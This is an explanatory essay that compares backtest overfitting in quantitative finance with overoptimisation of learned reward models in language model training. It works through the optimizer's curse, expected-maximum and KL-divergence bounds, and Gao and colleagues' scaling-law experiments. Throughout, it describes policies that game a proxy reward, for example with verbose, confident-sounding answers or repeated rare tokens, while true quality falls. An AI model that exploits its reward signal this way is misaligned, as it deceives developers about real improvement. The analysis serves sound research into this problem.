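# What backtest overfitting research teaches about overoptimising learned reward models

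## Backtests, reward models and the comparison between them

Backtest overfitting occurs in quantitative finance when an investor tests many trading strategies on the same historical data, keeps the one with the best record, and then earns less from it than the record suggested. In language model training, developers adjust a model so that its answers score highly on a second model, the reward model, which stands in for human judges. Reward model overoptimisation occurs when, past some point, the scores keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. In both cases, someone searches many candidates using an imperfect score and keeps whatever scores highest. Researchers in finance have built statistical tools for this situation, and how far these tools apply to reward models depends on how similar the two problems are.

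### Strategies and backtests

A trading strategy is a rule for when to buy and sell. One popular rule compares two moving averages of a stock's price, one over a short window of recent days and one over a longer window. The investor owns the stock whenever the short average is above the long one, on the theory that a price that has been rising will keep rising. In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) count at least five parameters that a researcher can tune even in the simplest version: the lengths of the two windows, an entry threshold and an exit threshold (how strong the signal must be before the rule buys or sells), and a stop-loss (the loss at which the rule sells regardless of the signal). Ten settings for each parameter would give 100,000 versions of the rule for a single stock, and billions of combinations across thousands of securities.

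A backtest is a simulation of how a strategy would have performed on historical data. The researcher runs the rule over, say, ten years of daily prices and records the profit or loss it would have made each day. A common way to reduce that record to one number is the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean excess return (the return above that of a risk-free asset such as a government note) divided by the standard deviation of the returns. With $q$ returns per year, the annual figure is

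$$\widehat{SR} = \frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}\sqrt{q}.$$

A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by 8% a year, with a standard deviation of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

The Sharpe ratio from a backtest is a rough estimate. If returns are independent and normally distributed, its standard deviation around the true value is about $1/\sqrt{y}$ after $y$ years. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) takes this result from earlier work by Andrew Lo. With four years of data, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so a worthless strategy will show a Sharpe ratio above 0.5 roughly one time in six. Recording a worthless strategy's returns hourly instead of daily does not reduce this error, which shrinks only with more years of data.

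Bailey and colleagues call data in-sample if the researcher used them to choose among strategies, and out-of-sample if they played no part in the choice. "In-sample" does not refer here to the window over which someone computes a moving average or estimates a forecasting equation. They use "overfitting" to describe the selection process, regardless of what happens inside the individual strategies.

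### Reward models and the search against them

Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an open question, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models with human feedback, Nathan Lambert gives the example of two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. One names and explains Rayleigh scattering, while the other mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator picks the first, and the two answers and the annotator's choice become one training example.

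A reward model turns many such comparisons into a score. Developers usually take a language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number $r$, and fit it using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $a$ and $b$,

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}.$$

A response that scores one point higher than its rival should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. Only differences in score matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Training adjusts $r$ to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

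The score, called the proxy reward from here on, then guides a search. Developers want to improve a model called the policy, which defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Best-of-n draws $n$ responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the policy. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the policy's parameters over many rounds, each time sampling responses, scoring them and making high-scoring ones more likely.

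Both methods move the output away from where the policy started. Researchers measure how far with the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\pi$ the optimised one. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. A policy that kept only a thousandth of the starting distribution, by probability, and left the proportions within it alone would be at $\log 1000$, or about 6.9 nats. For best-of-n the standard formula is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 0.6 nats for $n=4$ and 5.9 for $n=1000$. In reinforcement learning developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, describes this as the most popular form of control as of 2026. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recommend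 it for cases where the reward model is "noisy or misspecified", two conditions that call for different remedies.

Developers want high gold reward, meaning the true quality of the responses. Measuring it with people requires a great many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back a tenth of these for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Because they could query the gold model at any time, they could track gold reward as it rose and then fell during optimisation against the proxy.

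### What corresponds to what

| Role in the search | Backtesting | Reward model optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | One strategy with its parameters set | One response, or one policy |
| Score that decides the choice | In-sample backtest score, such as the Sharpe ratio | Proxy reward |
| Aim of the choice | Later performance | Gold reward |
| Data behind the score | Years of returns | Number of comparisons |
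| Amount of search | Number of strategies tried | $n$ in best-of-n, KL divergence in reinforcement learning |

The analogy is weakest in the row on data. A backtest scores each strategy directly on historical returns, whereas preference comparisons train a reward model, which then scores responses that no annotator has seen. Because the same parameters produce every score, a mistake about one long-winded answer is likely to recur on others.

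The same difference affects what counts as a fair test. An investor can test a strategy on prices from new years. Scoring a policy's responses to new prompts with the old reward model is a much weaker test, because the scores still contain that model's errors. The counterpart of out-of-sample performance is the gold reward or, if that is unavailable, a score from a reward model trained on different comparisons.

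The amount of data and the amount of search are separate quantities in both fields. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how performance depends on each, using up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They concluded that optimising a reward resembles picking from a series of independent normal draws with the help of noisy comparisons. This is close to the simplest model of a backtest search. However, Bailey and colleagues start from a case where all the strategies are equally worthless and only the noise varies, whereas the responses in Aouad and colleagues' model differ in quality, so searching can find better ones.

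### Selection among responses, policies and reward models

"Trial" has more than one meaning in the table because developers select at three levels when building and using a reward model, and the data and errors differ at each level.

In best-of-n, the candidates are responses to a single prompt, the reward model is fixed, and no new data are added. The relevant error is the gap between proxy and gold reward for each response, and the search favours responses that the reward model overrates. Several authors describe this in terms from finance and statistics. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) defines a "hacking gap" as the expected reward model error at the selected response, and describes best-of-n as overfitting to the reward model's errors. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the same effect as a winner's curse, in which the best-scoring candidate's measured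 score tends to exceed its true value.

Reinforcement learning produces a series of saved versions of the policy, called checkpoints, and developers have to pick one. Each candidate's score is an average of proxy reward over many prompts. Averaging removes most of the error peculiar to single responses, but not error that runs the same way on most prompts, such as extra credit for length. A second reward model can expose some of that shared error. Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split preference data in half and trained one reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against one of the two, and after about 150,000 training samples its gains no longer carried over to the other. Without a separate scorer, the problem is easy to miss. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) gives several reasons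 for not reading its own fits as a universal law, including that the same learned evaluator selected the checkpoints. When the evaluator that picks the best checkpoint also supplies the reported score, that score is in-sample in the same sense as in finance.

Developers may also train several reward models, with different sizes or training data, and keep the one that best predicts held-out comparisons. This is the search in the process most like a backtest, because every candidate is scored directly on a fixed set of records and the error in that score is ordinary sampling error. That error is also fairly small. If a reward model is 70% accurate on 10,000 held-out comparisons, the number that Gao and colleagues set aside, the standard error of its accuracy is about half a percentage point.

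The larger worry is that held-out comparisons resemble the training data, while an optimised policy may produce responses that don't. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the resulting difference in prediction quality the reward-model generalisation gap, and warns that a reward model with high held-out accuracy can still fail systematically on a subgroup of prompts. Gao and colleagues hypothesised that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of training data, but found only weak evidence for this. Adjusting for the number of reward models tried would therefore correct a small error, but could leave a large one caused by the difference between held-out responses and those of the optimised policy.

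### Overfitting and overoptimisation

Overfitting happens when a finite sample is unrepresentative. In a pure case of this, Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of prices as a random walk, in which no strategy can have skill. They then searched 8,800 monthly trading rules that differed in the day of entry, the holding period, the stop-loss and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. The Sharpe ratio was a sound target, but the rule scored well only because it happened to suit those 1,000 days, and testing it on another 1,000 days would have shown this.

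Overoptimisation means pushing the proxy reward past the point where gold reward stops rising, and the usual explanation is that the score is the wrong target. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which training accuracy improves while held-out accuracy falls, though both measure the same task on different data. An overoptimised policy does get better at earning proxy reward, but that reward does not quite match what users want. His examples are verbose, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than plainer ones, and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

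Gao and colleagues suggest that overfitting can be seen as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. The proxy is the score on a finite set of samples, and the real objective includes performance beyond them. On this reading, an in-sample Sharpe ratio is also a proxy. Some authors instead treat overoptimisation as part of overfitting. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), for example, introduces it as the best-known problem that arises because reward models, being learned from data, can overfit.

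Lambert is right about the policy, whose proxy reward can stay high on new prompts. But the reward model is itself fitted to a finite sample, so some of its errors may come from overfitting at that earlier step. The rare tokens are a plausible example, since a chance pattern in one training set need not recur in another. Lambert himself lists overfitting of the reward model as one possible source of the failures, along with its inability to represent the preferences and flaws in how the policy is optimised, and calls it an open question which of them is responsible. The experiment by Gao and colleagues shows that bad labels are not necessary for overoptimisation, because gold reward fell even though the labels agreed with it by construction.

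Leo Gao, posting as leogao in an online discussion of that experiment, distinguished three gaps. A reward model is less valid on responses unlike its training data, it does not capture even the training data perfectly, and the data do not perfectly reflect what people intend. The third gap is least like backtest noise, because collecting more labels of the same kind reproduces it. It is also hard to avoid because, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes, preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, and have many dimensions that a reward model reduces to one number. Part of each of the other two gaps comes from which comparisons the developers happened to collect, and part would remain if they collected a new set of the same size.

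That thought experiment gives a way to say precisely what "behaves like backtest noise" means. Suppose developers discarded their comparisons, gathered an equal number of new ones in the same way, and retrained the reward model, many times over. The proxy reward for a response could then be written as

$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) + b(x,y) + e(x,y),$$

where $r$ is the gold reward, $b$ is the average error across all the retrainings, and $e$ is the part that changes from one to the next. The term $e$ is the counterpart of luck in a backtest. It averages out over repetitions, and a fresh sample redraws it. The term $b$ comes back every time, as it would in a backtest that ignored trading costs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents an error of this kind as a spurious feature that the preference data reward but that has no intrinsic tie to acceptability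 in deployment. Statistical corrections for selection luck work from the scatter in the scores, and $b$ produces no scatter across the retrainings. How useful finance's methods are for reward models therefore depends on which part of the error is $e$, and on whether a search exploits mainly that part or mainly $b$.

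## Why the best of many candidates looks better than it is

A search can exploit any error that differs between candidates, whether or not that error would recur in newly collected data. The winner's curse therefore arises even when every score is right on average. Decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse, a term that the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) traces to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler.

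### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three alternatives, each with a true value of zero. An analyst estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased, but a decision maker who picks the highest will expect a value of 0.85 on average and get zero. The average disappointment grows with the number of alternatives, to 1.03 standard deviations for four and 1.54 for ten.

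Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the effect is general. Let $v_i$ be the true value of alternative $i$ and $\hat v_i$ its estimate. Let $w$ be the alternative with the highest estimate and $j$ the one that is truly best. Then

$$\hat v_w - v_w \;\ge\; \hat v_w - v_j \;\ge\; \hat v_j - v_j.$$

The left inequality holds because no alternative has a higher true value than $j$, and the right one because no alternative has a higher estimate than $w$. If the estimates are unbiased, the expression on the right averages zero over many repetitions, so the overestimate on the left averages zero or more. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent of each other.

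The overestimate shrinks as the true values of the alternatives move further apart, because luck then has less influence on which one is chosen. Smith and Winkler also simulated three alternatives with evenly spaced true values, but a mistake in the simulation made the published results too small. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the correct figures. With a spacing of one standard deviation of the error in the estimates, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22), and the decision maker picks the best alternative 73% of the time. With a spacing of three standard deviations, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07 and the success rate rises to 98%.

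The effect is also smaller when the candidates share errors. Smith and Winkler give the example of a company that compares several ways to develop an oil field, using the same estimate of how much oil is in the ground for every valuation. If that estimate is too high, all the valuations are too high, and their ranking may not change. Similarly, if a reward model adds the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt, the same response still wins. If it gives extra credit for length, the responses don't all gain the same amount, and the search will favour the longer ones.

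### The expected maximum of N draws

Bailey and colleagues apply the same reasoning to trading strategies whose true Sharpe ratio is zero. With one year of data, the estimated Sharpe ratio of such a strategy is approximately a standard normal draw. The expected highest estimate among $N$ independent strategies of this kind is therefore the expected maximum of $N$ such draws.

There is no simple exact formula for this number. Bailey and colleagues use a result from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest of many draws behaves. As $N$ grows, the maximum of $N$ normal draws, once shifted and rescaled, approaches a fixed shape known as the Gumbel distribution, whose mean is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, $\gamma \approx 0.577$. Write $Z^{-1}[p]$ for the value that a standard normal draw falls below with probability $p$. The required shift is $\alpha = Z^{-1}[1-1/N]$ and the scale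 is $\beta = Z^{-1}[1-1/(Ne)] - \alpha$. The expected maximum is then about $\alpha + \gamma\beta$, or

$$E[\max\nolimits_N] \approx (1-\gamma)\,Z^{-1}\!\left[1-\frac{1}{N}\right] + \gamma\, Z^{-1}\!\left[1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right].$$

For ten strategies, the two values of $Z^{-1}$ are 1.28 and 1.79, and the formula gives 1.57. A researcher who tests ten worthless strategies on one year of data should therefore expect the best to show a Sharpe ratio of 1.57 and to earn nothing above the risk-free rate afterwards. The approximation is good even for so few trials, since the exact value, from a table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, is 1.54. Four years of data would halve the standard error, which lowers the expected best Sharpe ratio to 0.79. Solving the formula for the number of years gives what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length.

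The formula assumes independent trials, which real searches seldom have. For Bailey and colleagues' search over 8,800 trading rules on random prices, it predicts a best Sharpe ratio of about 1.9, but the actual best was 1.27. Much of the shortfall is probably because many of the rules overlap. For example, a rule that buys on the 11th trading day of the month and holds for four days has nearly the same returns as one that buys on the same day and holds for five.

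A simpler upper bound shows how slowly the luck grows. For any positive number $t$, the quantity $e^{t\max}$ is one of the terms $e^{tx_1},\dots,e^{tx_N}$, so it cannot exceed their sum. Each term has an expected value of $e^{t^2/2}$ when $x_i$ is standard normal. Jensen's inequality, which here means that the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, then gives

$$e^{t\,E[\max]} \le E\!\left[e^{t\max}\right] \le N e^{t^2/2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E[\max] \le \frac{\ln N}{t} + \frac{t}{2}.$$

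The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\ln N}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. This bound also holds for correlated trials, because the expected value of a sum does not depend on correlations. It is loose for small searches, giving 2.15 for ten trials when the expected maximum is 1.54. But it shows that the expected maximum from luck grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of trials, reaching 2.51 for 100 trials and 3.24 for 1,000.

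### The limit set by the KL divergence

Best-of-n has an obvious number of trials, but reinforcement learning does not. KL divergence gives a way to treat both, and the standard formula for best-of-n takes only a few steps to derive. For each response, let $u$ be the fraction of the starting policy's responses, by probability, that have a lower proxy reward. If no two responses tie, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the starting policy. The highest of $n$ such values has density $nu^{n-1}$. The density under the starting policy is 1, so the KL divergence is the average of the log of $nu^{n-1}$ over the selected responses:

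$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\,E[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ under that density. For $n=100$ the result is $4.61-0.99$, or 3.62 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs that have different rewards. As $n$ grows, best-of-n picks the better output almost every time and the KL divergence approaches its maximum of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing. The formula fails here because the same output appears repeatedly among the $n$ samples. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is off by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is 0.02 nats for $n=100$ and $\delta$ of one in a million. It is therefore accurate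 for paragraphs of text but can be badly wrong for one-word answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the upper bound to cases where different responses can have the same reward.

The KL divergence in turn limits how far any policy can raise a score. Let $s$ be a score with mean $\mu$ under the starting policy $\pi_0$. Suppose that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, in the sense that $E_{\pi_0}[e^{t(s-\mu)}] \le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$ for every $t$. Statisticians call such a score sub-Gaussian. Then for every policy $\pi$,

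$$E_\pi[s] - \mu \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

The proof, which Aouad and colleagues give in a few lines, relies on the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. Take any function $f$ of the response, and let $\pi_f$ be the starting policy reweighted by $e^f$, so that $\pi_f = \pi_0 e^f / E_{\pi_0}[e^f]$. Writing out the KL divergence from $\pi$ to this reweighted policy gives

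$$0 \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_f) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - E_\pi[f] + \log E_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^f\right].$$

Now set $f = t(s-\mu)$ for some positive $t$. The sub-Gaussian condition says that the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Moving $E_\pi[f]$ to the other side and dividing by $t$ leaves

$$E_\pi[s]-\mu \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

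The best choice is $t = \sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}/\sigma$, which makes both terms on the right equal to $\sigma\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, and their sum is the bound.

The argument holds however the developers obtained the policy. As Mroueh points out, a better training algorithm cannot beat this square-root growth, and only a reward with heavier tails under the starting policy could. When the score is exactly normal, reweighting the starting policy by $e^{ts}$ reaches the limit, raising the mean score by $t\sigma^2$ at a KL divergence of $t^2\sigma^2/2$ nats. Best-of-n gains slightly less for the same divergence, as the following figures for a standard normal score show.

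| $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Expected maximum, exact | Bailey and colleagues' approximation | KL bound, $\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ | Simple bound, $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.57 | 1.67 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.53 | 2.69 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.44 | 3.72 |

At $n=100$, best-of-n achieves 93% of the gain that any policy could get from 3.62 nats.

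The score $s$ can be any function of the response, including the reward model's error (proxy reward minus gold reward). If that error is sub-Gaussian, the bound limits the overestimate, because the average error of the optimised policy's responses can exceed that of ordinary responses by at most $\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ times the error's standard deviation. The bound covers both the changing part of the error, $e$, and the recurring part, $b$. The strongest part of the analogy is that the same mathematics describes a backtest, where the strategies are fixed and chance determines which years of data the researcher has, and best-of-n, where the reward model is fixed and chance determines which responses the policy produces.

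### Selection as a use of information

Aouad and colleagues trace the square-root dependence to Russo and Zou (2015), *How much does your data exploration overfit?*. Their paper studies adaptive data analysis, in which researchers decide what to examine or report after looking at the data. In one example, an analyst has data on 1,000 people, computes how strongly each of 2,000 genes correlates with weight loss, and reports the gene with the highest correlation. A second analyst first looks at some plots, drops the genes with low activity, and then picks the highest correlation among the rest. Standard corrections cover the first procedure, but counting the hypotheses the second analyst tested is much harder.

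Russo and Zou's answer is to measure how much the choice depends on the noise. Let $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m$ be the estimates that the analyst could report, $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_m$ their true values, and $T$ the index of the one that the analyst does report. If each estimate's error is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$, then

$$\left|E[\phi_T - \mu_T]\right| \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;\phi)}.$$

Here $I(T;\phi)$ is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates, in nats. It is zero when the choice is independent of the estimates and rises as the choice depends on them more closely. It is also the average, over the possible winners, of the KL divergence between the distribution of the estimates when candidate $i$ wins and their overall distribution. Russo and Zou's proof therefore uses the inequality above once for each possible winner.

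When an investor picks the best of $m$ independent and equally worthless strategies, each is equally likely to win, so the mutual information is $\log m$. The bound becomes $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$, the simple bound from the backtest case. If the investor chooses on one set of data and measures performance on a separate, independent set, the mutual information and the bias are both zero, regardless of how many strategies were compared.

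Between these extremes, luck can inflate the best score far less than one would expect from the number of candidates. Russo and Zou describe a biologist who measures thousands of markers and keeps the one that varies most between samples. If the data are normally distributed, a sample's variance is independent of the error in its mean, so the estimate of the marker's average level remains unbiased. An analyst can also reduce the bias by picking at random from the top $m_0$ of $m$ candidates. If all the candidates are worthless, this lowers the bound on the bias to $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(m/m_0)}$, but the analyst may pass over the top score.

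Real differences between candidates also reduce the bias. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 estimates, only one of which had a true value above zero, and found that the bias shrank as they raised that value from one to four standard deviations. That candidate was selected more often, so the choice depended less on noise. Smith and Winkler's example with three alternatives shows the same pattern.

All of these bounds depend on the tails of the estimates' distributions. *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) argues that mutual information does not suit every distribution and proposes alternatives that work better for heavy-tailed estimates.

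### How much of the gain is real

In a search among worthless strategies the whole gain is luck. Responses to a prompt do differ in quality, so part of the gain in proxy reward should be real. Gao and colleagues describe the simplest model of this, in which the proxy reward $\hat X$ equals the gold reward $X$ plus noise $Z$ that is independent of it. If $X$ and $Z$ are both normal, the expected gold reward of a response with proxy reward $\hat x$ is

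$$E[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = E[X] + \left(\hat x - E[X] - E[Z]\right)\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

The bracket is the amount by which the response's proxy reward exceeds the average. The fraction is the slope of a regression of gold reward on proxy reward, which is their covariance divided by the variance of the proxy. The noise is independent of $X$, so that covariance equals $\operatorname{Var}(X)$. Gao and colleagues prove that the formula also holds approximately when the noise is not normal but stays within narrow limits.

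Suppose that gold reward and noise each have a variance of one. The proxy reward then has a variance of two and a standard deviation of 1.41. The best of 100 responses has a proxy reward that is on average $2.51\times1.41$, or about 3.55, above the mean. Gold reward accounts for half of the proxy's variance, so the expected gold reward rises by half of this amount, 1.77, and the other 1.77 is an overestimate. Selecting on the gold reward itself would have raised it by 2.51. The noise therefore makes the selected response worse on average than the best available, and makes its expected gain over the mean look twice as large as it is.

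If the noise variance were three times the gold variance, the proxy gain would be 5.02, and only a quarter of it would be real. If there were no gold variance, as with the ten worthless strategies, none of the gain would be real. The backtest and reward model formulas therefore come from the same model with different parameter values.

To remedy the optimizer's curse, Smith and Winkler recommend an adjustment of this type, which combines each estimate with a prior belief about what such alternatives are usually worth. A decision maker who then picks the highest adjusted value will not be disappointed on average. Ben-Haim questions where the probability distributions should come from. For a reward model, someone would have to estimate how much of the variance in proxy reward is noise.

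In the additive model, going from 100 responses to 1,000 raises the expected proxy gain from 3.55 to 4.58 and the expected gold gain from 1.77 to 2.29. The gap between them also widens from 1.77 to 2.29. More search can never lower the expected gold reward in this model, because the expected maximum always increases with $n$ and the fraction of the proxy gain that is real is positive whenever the responses differ in quality. But each additional response improves the expected gold reward by less than the one before, while the proxy's overstatement keeps growing.

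Gold reward eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so they concluded that either the noise violates the model's assumptions or something besides selection on noise also contributes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* uses the term "winner's curse" for the whole pattern of gold reward rising and then collapsing. With independent normal noise, however, the winner's curse explains only the gap between proxy and gold reward. A fall in gold reward requires a different kind of error, such as heavy-tailed error or error that gets worse as responses become less like the reward model's training data.

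## How performance changes as search increases

If a reward model's errors were independent normal noise, gold reward would keep rising with more search, but ever more slowly. Gao and colleagues measured how gold reward actually changes, and many later experiments copy their design. Finance researchers have had to measure the effect of search less directly, by comparing backtests with the returns the chosen strategies later earned.

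### The rise and fall of gold reward

The policies in Gao's experiment were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human-written answers to a wide range of instructions. The main runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled gold reward to a variance of one.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten samples, the response with the highest proxy reward was the correct answer, "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100 samples, the top response was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Among 30,000 samples, it was a definition of a pothole, with a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. The gold reward model scored the pothole definition above the correct answer, so even a gold reward model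 can be wrong. Results from a single prompt are also too erratic to show a trend.

Averaged over many prompts, gold reward rose smoothly, levelled off and then fell. Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and settled on one for each search method. Let $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ be the distance from the starting policy, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ now stand for two constants fitted separately for each method. Then

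$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. (This is the distance at which the maximum occurs, although one caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$, which is zero when $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1$. Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the maximum scores.

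| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

The best-of-n curve is very flat when plotted against the number of samples. Suppose it peaks at $n=1000$, or 5.9 nats. The policy would reach three quarters of the peak gain at half the distance, which takes only 11 samples. It would still have 91% of the peak gain at $n=60{,}000$, and would lose the whole gain only at about 50 billion samples. A developer who draws somewhat too many samples wastes computation but does little harm.

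In reinforcement learning, the position of the peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. If the ratio is 2, the peak is at 7.4 nats. Reducing $\beta$ by a fifth raises the ratio to 2.5 and moves the peak to 20 nats. Small errors in the fitted constants therefore change the recommended stopping point a lot. The formula also has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it cannot be right for very small changes to the policy. Alternatives with a finite slope at $d=0$ either extrapolated worse or needed a third constant.

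No formula fitted the proxy reward well. At larger distances it grew roughly in proportion to $d$, the fastest growth that a score with normal tails allows, and extrapolations from small distances underestimated it.

### A test of the formulas on new data

Trying several formulas on the same curves and keeping the best is itself a search, so the chosen formula may fit well by luck. Gao and colleagues guarded against this for best-of-n. They chose the formula using data only up to $n=1000$, about 6 nats, and then ran a new experiment up to $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The formula accurately predicted the new part of the curve. In finance this would be called an out-of-sample test, and it was a demanding one because the new data lay outside the range of the old.

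The researchers tested the reinforcement learning formula less strictly. They fitted its constants to the early part of each curve and checked them against the rest, but the later data were already available when they chose the form of the equation.

### Reward model size, data and policy size

With the policy and the amount of data fixed, larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ under both search methods, and the constants changed roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fit all sizes. Larger reward models therefore allowed more search before performance declined, and performance reached a higher peak.

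More comparisons also raised gold reward and reduced the decline, though the constants varied less regularly than they did with reward model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted preferences little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons raised gold reward substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not change it. Similarly, investors cannot make a Sharpe ratio more precise by recording returns more often over the same years.

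Policy size mattered less, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, which are too few to establish a trend. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from search, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

### What KL divergence fails to measure

It took far more KL divergence to improve the responses with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n, and also far more to make them worse. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$ in best-of-n, but it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, because each step modifies the policy produced by the previous one.

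KL divergence counts every change in the distribution of responses, whether or not the change affects either reward. For example, if a policy uses two greetings equally often and neither affects the score, switching to only one of them adds 0.69 nats without improving the score. Best-of-n makes few such changes because it selects only on proxy reward. For normally distributed scores, it achieves over 90% of the largest gain possible at the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning can change the policy in ways unrelated to reward, so 10 nats from reinforcement learning may represent much less search than 10 nats from best-of-n. A KL limit that proved safe for one method is therefore weak evidence of what limit is safe for the other.

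The two methods look more alike when proxy reward measures the amount of search. On that scale, reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward but reached a higher peak in gold reward.

The same problem limits what a KL penalty can do. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in most of their runs. When they varied it, a stronger penalty increased proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably increase gold reward at that divergence. The penalty only made gold reward settle sooner. They compare this effect to early stopping and warn that it may depend on their training settings.

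### Experiments with other methods and newer models

Direct alignment algorithms, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known, train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. They raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the starting policy as the baseline. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that overoptimisation still occurs, even though there is no fixed scorer to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such algorithms and seven strengths of KL control. GPT-4 then judged how often each model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

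As KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell. When the control was weak, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after training on only a quarter of the data and got worse as training continued. These runs had not yet repeated any comparison, so repetition cannot explain the decline.

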